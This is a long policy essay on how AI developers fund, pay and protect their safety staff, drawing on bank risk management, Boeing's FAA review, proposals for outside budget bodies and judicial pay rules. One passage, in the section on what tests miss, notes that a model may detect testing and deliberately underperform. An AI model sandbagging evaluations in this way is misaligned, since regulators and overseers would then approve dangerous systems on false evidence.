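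The evidence on banks concerns the risk officer's standing more than how her pay is structured. Banks that scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's risk-management index did better in the crisis. The index covers 72 listed companies from among the 100 largest US bank holding companies. These 72 held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the index's six parts describe the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two measure how experienced and active the board's risk committee is.

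Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's extreme losses as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis (a typical difference between banks) had extreme losses about 11 percent smaller in 2007 and 2008. When they compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, an increase of the same size in the index was associated with losses about 13 percent smaller the following year.

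The risk officer's relative pay explains much less on its own. It had no statistically significant link to extreme losses in comparisons of the same bank over time. During the crisis, banks that had paid their risk officers relatively well earned better returns on their assets. But smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a more experienced and active risk committee.

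The pay data are also limited. US companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For the other observations, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the risk officer's salary was just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. They left out the officer's own shares and options, so the study cannot show whether equity biased anyone's judgement.

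A bank's general caution could still explain both its index and its smaller losses. To test this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from changes at other banks of similar size after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The predicted index was still linked to smaller losses, which suggests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk do not fully explain the link.

A related study by Keys and colleagues found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay. The higher pay may not have caused the difference. It may be a sign that the chief executive already listens to the risk manager, and copying the salary would not by itself make an AI developer's chief executive listen to its safety staff.

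### Boeing's engineers and the furlough list

Boeing is a closer test of who should judge performance, because some of its employees do work for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates part of that work to a unit of more than 1,000 Boeing staff, who approve designs, watch tests and inspect parts. Boeing pays them, but they must do this work independently of the company.

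Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led Congress to order an expert review of this arrangement and of the company's safety culture. Boeing had meanwhile tried to protect the unit by moving its administration away from the design engineers and business units in 2021 and appointing an ombudsperson in 2022 to whom members could take concerns.

The panel reported its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examining seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking sets the order in which a company sends staff home without pay.

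The details show how a supervisor's influence can survive a reorganisation:

- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, could take part in the annual audit of her work for the regulator.
- Managers who decided raises and promotions might also investigate safety reports from their own staff.
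- Some members of the unit described changes in their managers' behaviour and new assignments that they had not asked for.

Some employees also told the panel that they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The panel relied on interviews, surveys and documents and did not analyse pay records, so it could not determine how often managers had punished anyone. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did establish that managers had the opportunity to retaliate and that some employees were afraid, and fear alone can make a report less honest.

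These engineers had a legal duty to be independent and the backing of a government agency. A safety researcher at an AI developer usually has neither. Her work is also harder to judge by fixed standards, which makes retaliation easier to disguise. A manager who gives an alignment researcher a poor rating can say that her experiments were uninteresting, which will sometimes be true.

Boeing's executive bonuses also illustrate Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual award for 2022, so an executive who wanted a larger bonus had much more to gain from the other measures.

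The panel asked Boeing to create an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust. It also asked Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding people outside the unit, including company managers, from the annual audits. In September 2024, the FAA said in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

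### Would safety researchers leave for better pay?

The main objection to taking equity away from safety staff is that they might leave safety work. Competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for some of the most sought-after AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Few safety researchers are likely to get such offers, but many could do capability research, and recruiters know this.

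Suppose capability researchers earn $600,000 in salary and $1 million a year in shares, while equally skilled safety researchers earn only the salary. Some safety researchers would change jobs. Those who stayed would include the most committed and those with no other offers, and a manager might find it hard to tell them apart. It would also be harder to transfer staff into safety work. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work in late 2026, and it could hardly have moved them so quickly if each had to give up future shares. An outside body that set salaries once a year would also have been far too slow to keep up with the 2025 job market.

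Developers do not publish what they pay safety and capability researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether there is already a pay gap between the two groups. California requires employers to put salary ranges in job advertisements, but the ranges don't have to include equity, which is often the larger part of pay.

Most of this objection applies to low pay, though, and a developer could replace the shares with cash of about equal value. Paying an extra $1 million a year in cash to each of the 119 safety employees Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in March 2026 would have cost $119 million, about a third of 1 percent of the company's revenue in the year to September. Anthropic could afford this even if the true number of safety staff were several times larger.

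Equal value is hard to define because people disagree about what shares will be worth. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer $800,000 in cash to shares with an expected value of $1 million, and Cheng and colleagues' argument about risky firms depends on that preference. A researcher who expects her company's shares to triple would want much more than $1 million in cash instead. There may be many like her, since people who join AI developers tend to believe that AI will be enormously important.

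A subtler argument for equity is that colleagues take shareholders more seriously. A head of safety who earns a fraction of other executives' pay may struggle to win an argument with them, and one who gains nothing from a successful launch is easy to dismiss as not caring whether the company survives. The banking evidence on relative pay gives this argument a little support.

High pay can also help safety researchers speak freely, as long as they don't have to stay on good terms with management to collect it. Axios describes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and press executives for stronger safety measures. Their scarcity presumably explains both their pay and their influence. A researcher who has already sold $3 million of shares can resign in protest and still support herself, but one whose $3 million has not yet vested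 would lose all of it by resigning.

### Cash, deferral, board approval and job security

No single change to safety staff's pay addresses both their exposure to the share price and their boss's power over them. The table uses the earlier example of the researcher with $3 million who recommends a delay and expects the shares to fall by 4 percent.

| What she holds | Her loss if the shares fall 4% | Who decides her next raise |
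|---|---|---|
| $3 million in shares she can sell now | $120,000 | Management |
| $3 million in shares she must keep for four years | $120,000, or less if the price recovers | Management |
| $1.5 million in shares and $1.5 million in cash | $60,000 | Management |
| $3 million in cash | Nothing | Management |
| $3 million in shares, with board approval of her pay | $120,000 | Directors, probably on management's advice |

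**Cash pay** is the simplest way to remove the bias that comes from shares. It matters most for the few people who advise on whether to release a model, since their advice can move the share price. Alignment researchers who work on systems that don't exist yet seldom give such advice, and taking away their shares would risk losing them for little benefit. A developer could offer cash pay to anyone who moves into a release-testing job and buy the shares they already own at a fair price, since a tester who kept $3 million of old shares would be almost as biased as before.

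**Deferral** means paying a bonus years after the employee earns it. Under EU rules, banks must defer at least 40 percent of the bonuses of senior staff and others who can take large risks, generally for at least four years. They can also reduce the unpaid part if losses appear later. This suits traders, whose losses often appear after their profits. It would give an AI tester a reason to care how a model behaves after its release. But whoever can cancel the unpaid bonus would have power over her, much as OpenAI's exit documents gave the company power over people through equity they had already earned. Management should not have that power over people who check its products. The grounds for cancelling would also have to be narrow, such as hiding a test result. If an honest mistake were enough, a tester could protect her bonus by always recommending a delay.

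**Board approval of pay** takes the final decision away from the executives whose products the team examines. Boards already often have a say in the internal audit head's pay, and state regulators approve some utility executives' pay. But directors cannot judge the work of 200 researchers. They could decide the pay of the head of safety and perhaps ten senior staff, and set rules for everyone else. One rule might give safety researchers the same pay range as capability researchers of equal rank, and another might allow only the safety team's leaders to write safety researchers' performance reviews.

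The directors could also ask for an annual comparison of raises between employees who opposed a release and similar employees who did not. Boeing's panel had no such figures. The comparison would be rough, because a company might have only half a dozen open objectors in a year, but managers would know that they would have to explain to the directors if none of the objectors got a raise.

Some bank employees have **protection from dismissal**. EU law does not let a bank remove its head of risk management without the approval of the directors who supervise management. Most American employees can lose their jobs for almost any reason the law does not forbid. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. This would help a researcher who warned the authorities that a model could spread a pathogen,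 but would be less useful to one who only told her manager that two weeks of testing were not enough. It is also hard to prove in court that an employer withheld a raise in retaliation.

Some heads of safety will be bad at the job, and strong protection makes them harder to remove. A developer could give the head a fixed term of four years, allow only the independent directors to end it early, and require them to state their reasons. It could also promise not to reduce the head's pay during the term, as many constitutions promise judges. If the directors removed her for something other than misconduct, she could receive the rest of her pay. The company could then replace a poor head of safety, and she could give unwelcome advice without risking her income.

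Such a contract would protect her, but perhaps nobody else on the team. OpenAI ended the Superalignment team by reassigning its remaining members, so it didn't need to fire any of them. Preventing that would also require the directors' approval for transfers out of safety work, at least when management wants to move several people at once.

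## The case for a binding decision by an outside body

A rule that directors must approve transfers protects a safety team only as long as the directors want to protect it. The most demanding proposal would give an independent body the final decision on safety resources or pay, and the company would have to carry it out.

The argument for this has five premises:

1. Management tends to spend too little on safety.
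2. Boards do not reliably correct this.
3. An outside body would decide better.
4. Somebody can define the decision clearly enough to enforce it.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

A developer bears only part of the harm its models could do, which supports the first premise, though Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run is a fair counterexample. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive supports the second premise, as does directors' dependence on executives for information. This section accepts both premises for the sake of argument.

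The list omits a comparison with other remedies. Even if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, a different remedy might achieve the same benefits with fewer drawbacks, and governments should then use that one.

An imaginary developer, Larkspur, will help to test the other three premises. It spends $10 billion a year on research. About $400 million of this pays for safety work that brings in no revenue: $160 million for 100 staff, at $1.6 million each, and $240 million for their compute. Another $600 million pays for refusal training and similar work that makes the models safer, but that Larkspur would fund anyway to please customers. The remaining $9 billion goes to making its models more capable.

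### What current rules require

Larkspur could probably obey every AI rule now in force in Europe and the United States without spending more on its safety team. The rules mention resources and independence, but they let the company decide how much of each to provide.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed. Measure 8.2, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the safety resources that directors oversee to be "appropriate" for the risks, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. That definition sets no amount, so Larkspur could call $400 million appropriate while a rival with the same models settled on $100 million.

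Measure 8.3 gives examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. One is that the company gives safety staff suitable incentives and enough independence to assess risks without bias, but a company could lack this and point to other indicators instead. Under Measure 8.1, which is a little firmer, a company can presume that it complies if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

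Before selling a model, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, what access and other resources its internal testing teams received. An outside body therefore already learns something about a safety team's resources, although it has no figure to compare them with. A company that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

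California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. It sets no minimum budget or headcount. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 also seems similar, though it is less certain that it contains no resource requirements.

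In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models and "empower an internal team" to make sure the monitoring works, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things, and an independent committee of directors will receive everyone's reports. The internal team will presumably need money, but the passages on the four layers don't specify an amount. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so a company can apparently pick an auditor it likes.

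### The industry's planned standards body

AI developers are themselves building the closest thing to a new outside body. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and plan to do so without government oversight.

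According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the new authority would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. It might also test models itself. The article reports no plan for the authority to set anyone's safety budget or pay.

The body would not be independent if the three companies could appoint or replace its leaders. They have already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about running it. Founders have to choose the first chief executive of almost any organization, so this is not a serious objection, but later appointments matter more. If the companies also fund the body through voluntary contributions, any of them could withdraw its money after a decision it disliked.

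Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the developers first wanted federal oversight and that their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA is formally private, but the law requires most brokers to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. A copy without compulsory membership and federal supervision could not order Larkspur to do anything it had not agreed to. It would have even less influence over Meta, whose chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

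### Would an outside body decide better?

An outside body would know less than the executives it overruled, and most of what it knew would come from them. Dario Amodei acknowledges the problem in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) cites this sentence as an admission that a report can run to hundreds of pages and still be incomplete. A company that wanted a small safety budget could report that its researchers had run out of promising ideas, and an official would struggle to disprove this.

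But the body can improve on management's decision without finding the right amount, as long as its figure leaves a lower total of safety spending and expected harm. Take the invented disaster used earlier, with $1 trillion of harm and a 1 percent chance without safety work. A company that bears a tenth of the harm spends $347 million, while the best amount for society is $1,498 million. Any figure between $347 million and about $5,350 million, more than three times the best amount, would leave society better off than the company's own choice.

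If the company instead bore nine-tenths of the harm, it would spend $1,445 million, and the outside body could improve on that only by choosing a figure between $1,445 million and $1,552 million. An official with poor information would probably choose a figure outside that range.

The amount of expertise the outside body needs depends on how badly the company underspends on safety. The body's poor information is a weak objection if developers severely neglect safety, but a nearly decisive one if their spending is already close to right. This reasoning assumes that money spent under orders works as well as money spent willingly. That assumption is generous to the outside body, because executives who think an expense is pointless seldom supervise it well.

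An outside body could also compare several developers' figures, which a single company's management cannot do. If four companies gave similar safety teams a tenth of their chips and Larkspur gave its team a fiftieth, the body would have good reason to ask why, even if it understood none of the experiments.

#### Capture by the industry

The other doubt is whose interests the body would serve. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also reports his objection to a FINRA for AI, which he expects would become a government agency in all but name and make developers wait for permission to release models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that a system designed for developers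 with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it.

These critics fear that the body would protect big developers from competition, while safety advocates more often fear that it would be too lenient with those developers. A body that favored big developers could do both, by approving low safety budgets for them and requiring paperwork that a newcomer cannot afford.

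How heavily a rule burdens newcomers depends on its design. A spending floor of 8 percent would cost a start-up with a $20 million research budget $1.6 million, the same proportion as for Larkspur. An approval process that costs every applicant $5 million would take a quarter of the start-up's research budget and 0.05 percent of Larkspur's. A government worried about shutting out newcomers could set requirements as percentages or exempt small companies.

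Staffing is harder to fix. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares in them. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees became millionaires after it went public in November. An outside body that hired these employees would need to make them sell their shares so that they had no personal stake in Anthropic's success. It would also need to delay their return to the industry, because an official who hopes to work at Larkspur next year has a reason to favor the company now.

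Supporters of an outside body usually answer fears of capture by arguing that even a partly captured body would be less attached to the company's interests than the company's management is. I think that's right about budgets, provided everyone knows the body is weak. But customers, courts and legislators may scrutinize the company less once an official has approved its safety budget, and a bad approval could then be worse than none.

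### Can anyone define and enforce the decision?

Larkspur could meet an 8 percent floor immediately by counting its $600 million of refusal training as safety work. If the definition excluded that training, Larkspur would have to spend another $400 million, as much as it now spends on safety work that earns nothing.

Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. thezvi takes this as evidence that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" when it has to, and doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined developer from gaming it.

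It would help if the body defined safety work strictly. It could count only work on an approved list of topics, ask for the names of the people doing it and the records of the chips they used, and send an auditor to compare the two. This would catch a company that named sales staff as safety researchers, but it would be less useful when a real safety researcher spent most of the year making a product more reliable. The list of topics would also go out of date, and a company might avoid a good new idea because it did not yet count.

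Larkspur could shrink the research budget instead of broadening the definition of safety. If it reclassified $2 billion of research as product engineering, the 8 percent floor would fall from $800 million to $640 million with no change to the safety team's accounts. The body would therefore have to define research as well as safety.

A binding decision also needs a penalty. The $1 million maximum fine in SB 53 would be trivial next to a $400 million shortfall in safety spending. If auditors caught such a shortfall one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. A court might hesitate to impose that over a disagreement about whether a researcher's work counted as safety work. It would be simpler to bar a company from starting its next large training run until it had made up the shortfall, because that threatens something executives care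 about and requires no lawsuit over the size of a fine.

The premise holds better for some decisions than for others. Auditors can check whether a named tester received shares last year. They can also check whether the company paid a levy, since the money leaves its bank account. It is much harder for them to establish whether $800 million of work inside the company made anyone safer.

### Is it worth the cost?

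Under a narrow definition, the 8 percent floor would cost Larkspur another $400 million, doubling its safety budget. If its safety work is as effective as in the invented disaster, and forced spending works as well as willing spending, the extra money would prevent about $2.5 billion of expected harm, six times the cost. But the benefit falls in proportion to the danger, so the floor would only break even if the chance of disaster without any safety work were 0.16 percent, and below that it would be a waste. People who disagree about this premise may therefore disagree only about how dangerous AI is, not about outside bodies.

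#### Who is responsible after an accident?

An outside decision might also make executives worry less about whether the safety budget is enough, because it gives them a defence if something goes wrong. Suppose a Larkspur model helps criminals shut down a hospital network, and the hospital sues. Larkspur's lawyers will say that an expert public body considered the safety budget and found it sufficient, and the body will say that it relied on what Larkspur told it.

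A legislature can take away most of the compliance defence by stating that following the rules does not excuse negligence. Amodei recommends this for AI regulation in general. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that regulation should add to existing liability law rather than replace it.

A company told to spend at least $800 million can still be negligent for failing to spend $900 million, so liability can work alongside a minimum. That argument is less convincing when the outside body has approved the entire budget. A jury would reasonably wonder why Larkspur should pay damages for a decision that an official reviewed line by line, and directors might stop examining a budget that somebody else could reject.

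#### Losing ground to rivals

Sacks's main practical objection is that official approvals take years and that "China's gonna win if we do this". The concern about falling behind competitors has some merit even among American companies. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next training run.

A spending rule would slow Larkspur much less than an approval queue. If the extra $400 million came out of the $9 billion for capability research, and progress were proportional to spending, Larkspur would need a year to do what used to take about eleven and a half months, losing around 16 days a year to a rival with no such rule. For comparison, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, and Anthropic voluntarily gave up at least six weeks.

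A larger floor would change this. If Larkspur had to spend a third of its research budget on safety, the share Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed, and could not count refusal training, it would fall behind by almost four months every year. That would use up the low end of Amodei's estimate in under two years. Larkspur would also need about 830 safety staff instead of 100 if it kept the same ratio of people to money, and it might not find that many good people.

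The objection is therefore decisive against a very large floor imposed on a few companies, but fairly weak against a modest floor covering every developer in the country. Assuming that progress is proportional to spending is also pessimistic for the company, because the least promising $400 million of capability research probably contributes less than average.

### Four designs

An outside body could make quite different decisions about Larkspur. The table assumes the body thinks Larkspur should spend $800 million on safety work that brings in no revenue.

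| Design | The outside body decides | Larkspur decides | Effect at Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor of 8% | The minimum, and what counts towards it | Projects, people, pay and anything above the minimum | $400 million more for safety, or nothing if refusal training counts |
| Approval of the proposed budget | Whether the budget takes effect | What to propose, and how to use it | Anything from nothing to $400 million more |
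| Approval of pay rules | How the company pays and reviews safety staff | The budget, the headcount and whom to hire | No new money, but perhaps more honest advice |
| Levy of 1.6% | Whom to employ outside the company, and on what | Its own safety team | $160 million for outside staff, less any cuts inside |

The spending floor would require at most one decision a year from the outside body, and it would stay in force if the chief executive changed. But Larkspur would choose how to comply, and the easiest way to spend $400 million quickly is on chips. The safety team could end the year with three times as much compute and no new researchers to use it. A lower floor would do less good in an ordinary year but could still prevent a collapse in safety spending. A 4 percent floor, for instance, would not require Larkspur to spend more today, but it would stop management from cutting the team in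 half to launch a product.

**Budget approval** lets the body consider how the money would be spent. It could accept $600 million from a company with an excellent plan and reject $900 million from one that planned to buy chips and leave them idle. The body's power depends on what happens after it refuses a budget. Suppose it wants $800 million, management proposes $400 million, and last year's budget was $350 million. If a refusal keeps last year's budget in force, refusing would leave the safety team with less money, so the body will accept the $400 million. If a refusal stops Larkspur from starting a new training run, management will probably offer close to $800 million within a few days.

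The second version is the strongest of these designs and also the most dangerous to get wrong. A body with only three analysts could hold up a $10 billion research programme because none of them had had time to review the company's proposal. The body would need a deadline, after which the proposal would take effect, and enough staff to meet it without simply approving everything.

**Approval of pay rules** is a much smaller task for the outside body. The body might require Larkspur to pay cash to the 30 testers who advise on releases and to let only safety leaders write their reviews, but it would not set anyone's salary. If each tester now gets $1 million a year in shares, the change would require $30 million in cash, or 0.3 percent of the research budget, and Larkspur would keep the shares. An auditor could confirm compliance from payroll records in a week. The body could apply the same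 rules to every developer, so it would not need to know which company's experiments were promising.

These rules address biased advice but wouldn't give the safety team more chips, so they are most valuable at a company where honest advice would change what management does.

A levy takes the money out of Larkspur and pays people whom the company cannot promote, transfer or dismiss. At 1.6 percent of the research budget, it would raise $160 million, enough to pay 100 researchers at Larkspur's rates but not to buy them any compute.

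The nearest published proposal is voluntary and much smaller. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers put perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay outside assessors. It estimates contributions of $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large companies pay their financial auditors. If Larkspur invested $40 billion a year in data centres, it would contribute $20 million, enough to pay about a dozen people at its own rates.

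They would separate the assessors' pay from the company, citing Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They would also rotate assessors who work with a single developer and punish companies that retaliate against assessors. A legislature could turn this fund into a levy just by making the contributions compulsory.

Larkspur can't relabel money that has left its account, but it can cut its own safety budget from $400 million to $240 million and tell the public that total spending hasn't changed. A rule against such cuts would need a definition of internal safety work, and the body would again have to argue about whether refusal training counts. Outside staff would also need access to Larkspur's unreleased models. Levy money can buy chips anywhere, but only Larkspur has those models, and developers guard them closely. Outsiders would be better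 at finding problems than at fixing them, because somebody inside still has to change how the model is trained.

If I had to adopt one of the four tomorrow, I would choose the pay rules, because they cost little and a mistake would be easy to reverse. A low floor would be my second choice. Neither would do much about a developer determined to neglect safety, which is the case the five premises are mainly about.

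### Regulating results instead

A government could ignore budgets and check only whether the models are safe. Many products are already regulated this way. An aviation regulator, for example, tests whether a wing can survive a storm and does not usually consider how much the manufacturer spent on wing research.

Amodei's proposals of November 30 take this approach. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements, which Mathur describes:

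- Companies would assess the risks from poor alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- For 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help with research to improve future models.
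- Companies could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

None of these specifies how much a company should spend. Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. If he is right, a budget rule targets the wrong thing. Larkspur could double its safety spending and still release a dangerous model before its new researchers had finished their work.

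The power to block also changes budgets indirectly. Suppose a new model would earn Larkspur $15 million a day, so that a 60-day block would cost $900 million. If another $300 million of safety work would cut the chance of a block from 50 percent to 10 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by $360 million. Management would spend the money without being ordered to, and would have good reason to avoid waste. It would also choose the projects itself, so no one would have to decide whether refusal training counts as safety work.

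In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill of this kind, the Frontier Act, which would license independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

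The proposals differ a good deal in strength. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, whereas the government could under the plan Anthropic published eight days later. Larkspur would not have $900 million at stake if it ignored an evaluator without that power. The paper also finds that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on do not exist yet.

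#### What tests miss

Regulating results has its own information problem. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the federal centre that evaluates AI models has the expertise or funding to examine the most advanced ones. Letting developers choose their evaluators could also weaken the system. Anthropic's June plan would have companies hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, although paying the evaluator is itself a financial tie. The plan tries to prevent what The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls "evaluator shopping" by having a system rate evaluators and assign them to companies. The pooled fund would go further, because the developer would not be the evaluator's customer.

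A model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which the EU code includes in its definition of deception. A regulator that relied on tests could then confidently approve a dangerous model, and the mistake would be harder to notice if the company had spent heavily on passing the tests.

A block on release can also come too late. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never sell some of them. A model that helps to design its successor could do serious damage before any customer sees it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals and found that most could be read to cover internal use, but saw little sign of anyone governing it in practice. Anthropic's June plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, emphasized the government's power to block deployment,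 but Amodei's November proposals do cover internal use.

The information problem would be smaller if evaluators really had the same access as employees. They could ask the safety team whether it was getting its compute, and might have learned within weeks that OpenAI was refusing the Superalignment team's requests. They could publish such findings without any power over the budget. According to thezvi, developers have so far let evaluators in but withheld some of the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

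Regulating results is hardest for research on systems that do not exist yet, because Larkspur's management could neglect it for years without failing a test. Only Amodei's fifth principle covers this research directly, since Larkspur could not pass the next level of capability until its safety methods had improved enough. This works only if the regulator can tell whether alignment research has progressed. If it can, budgets hardly matter, because Larkspur will fund whatever research it needs to be allowed to continue.

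If it can't, a legislature that wants the research done has to pay for it or order someone else to. The legislature could use a modest levy to fund outside researchers for five years at a time, or set a low minimum for the compute a company gives its own researchers. Both measures would waste some money on work that led nowhere. They would also cover only a small part of a developer's safety spending. Executives would still control testing, monitoring and refusal training, knowing that a regulator could stop the release.

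## How public budgeting differs from corporate budgeting

Governments have long employed people whose job is to check them, much as a safety team checks an AI developer. A judge can order the government that pays her to release a prisoner, and an auditor can report that a minister wasted public money. Both would have a reason to hold back if the people they criticised could cut their pay or budgets, so many countries restrict such cuts by law. An AI developer could copy some of these restrictions, but others work only because a legislature or a court can make the government comply.

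### Judges' pay

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for protecting judges' pay from the legislature in 1788, when he was urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. "A power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will," he wrote in *The Federalist Papers No. 79*. He thought that judges could never be fully separate from a legislature if they depended on it for occasional grants. Under the Constitution, federal judges normally serve for life, and Congress may not reduce their pay while they are in office.

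Congress may raise judges' pay because, as Hamilton explained, a salary that seemed extravagant in 1788 might be inadequate half a century later. At 3 percent inflation, an unchanged salary loses about 45 percent of its purchasing power in 20 years, so Congress can still cut judges' real pay by doing nothing. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge had the same weakness because it did not grow with the company.

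The rule also protects only the judge's own salary. Congress decides each year how much to spend on clerks, courtrooms and computers. A similar rule at an AI developer would protect the head of safety's pay but would not guarantee her team any computing power.

Canada has a more elaborate system, which grew out of pay cuts in three provinces in the 1990s. Prince Edward Island cut the pay of public employees earning more than $28,000 by 7.5 percent, including three judges whose appeal the Supreme Court of Canada later heard. Defendants in criminal cases argued that judges whose pay the government could cut were not independent enough to try them.

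In *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada let provinces raise, cut or freeze judges' pay, but only after an independent commission had reported on it. A government may reject the commission's advice if it can show, in court if necessary, that its reasons are rational. A cut to nearly everyone on the public payroll is easy to defend, but one aimed only at judges may need a fuller explanation. No cut may take judges' pay below the basic minimum that the office requires.

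Judges may tell the government their concerns about pay but may not negotiate over it. Otherwise, a judge could be bargaining with the government while hearing its case. Manitoba's judges claimed that their government had used pay talks to press them to drop their constitutional challenge. A head of safety who negotiates her own raise with the chief executive while deciding whether to oppose his next release has a similar conflict of interest.

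The duty to give reasons has had some effect. In 2005 the same court accepted New Brunswick's, Ontario's and Alberta's reasons for paying judges less than their commissions had recommended, but rejected Quebec's.

The Canadian system falls between advice that a government can ignore and a binding outside decision. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with a $10 billion research budget, could set up a similar commission. If the commission recommended spending 8 percent of that budget on safety and management chose 5 percent, management would have to publish its reasons. Employees, customers and regulators would then see reasoning that developers now keep to themselves. But a Canadian government has to give good reasons because a court can overturn its decision. Larkspur could give weak ones, because nobody could ask a judge to review them unless a statute or contract allowed it.

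### Official watchdogs

Many countries have an independent fiscal institution, such as the Congressional Budget Office in the United States. These public bodies check the government's economic forecasts and spending plans, and they often embarrass the politicians who decide their budgets.

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for independent fiscal institutions, which assess government budgets. It recommends giving each institution enough resources for the tasks the law assigns it. It also recommends that governments publish each institution's funding and treat it like that of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. Multi-year funding commitments can further protect an institution from political pressure.

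The principles are only recommendations. Hungary's Fiscal Council began work in 2009 and criticised the budget plans of the government that took office in 2010. At the end of that year, the governing majority in parliament took away the council's staff and nearly all its money. The council was needed and officially independent, but the people it had criticised controlled parliament and could change the law.

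A developer could follow the OECD's advice on publicity and multi-year funding without any new law, but doing so would cost it much more than it costs a government. The Congressional Budget Office spends about $70 million a year, roughly 0.001 percent of federal spending, so Congress gains almost nothing by cutting that budget in a bad year. Larkspur spends $400 million on dedicated safety work, which is 4 percent of its research budget, and more than half of the $400 million pays for compute that other teams would like to use.

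### NASA's engineers after the Columbia accident

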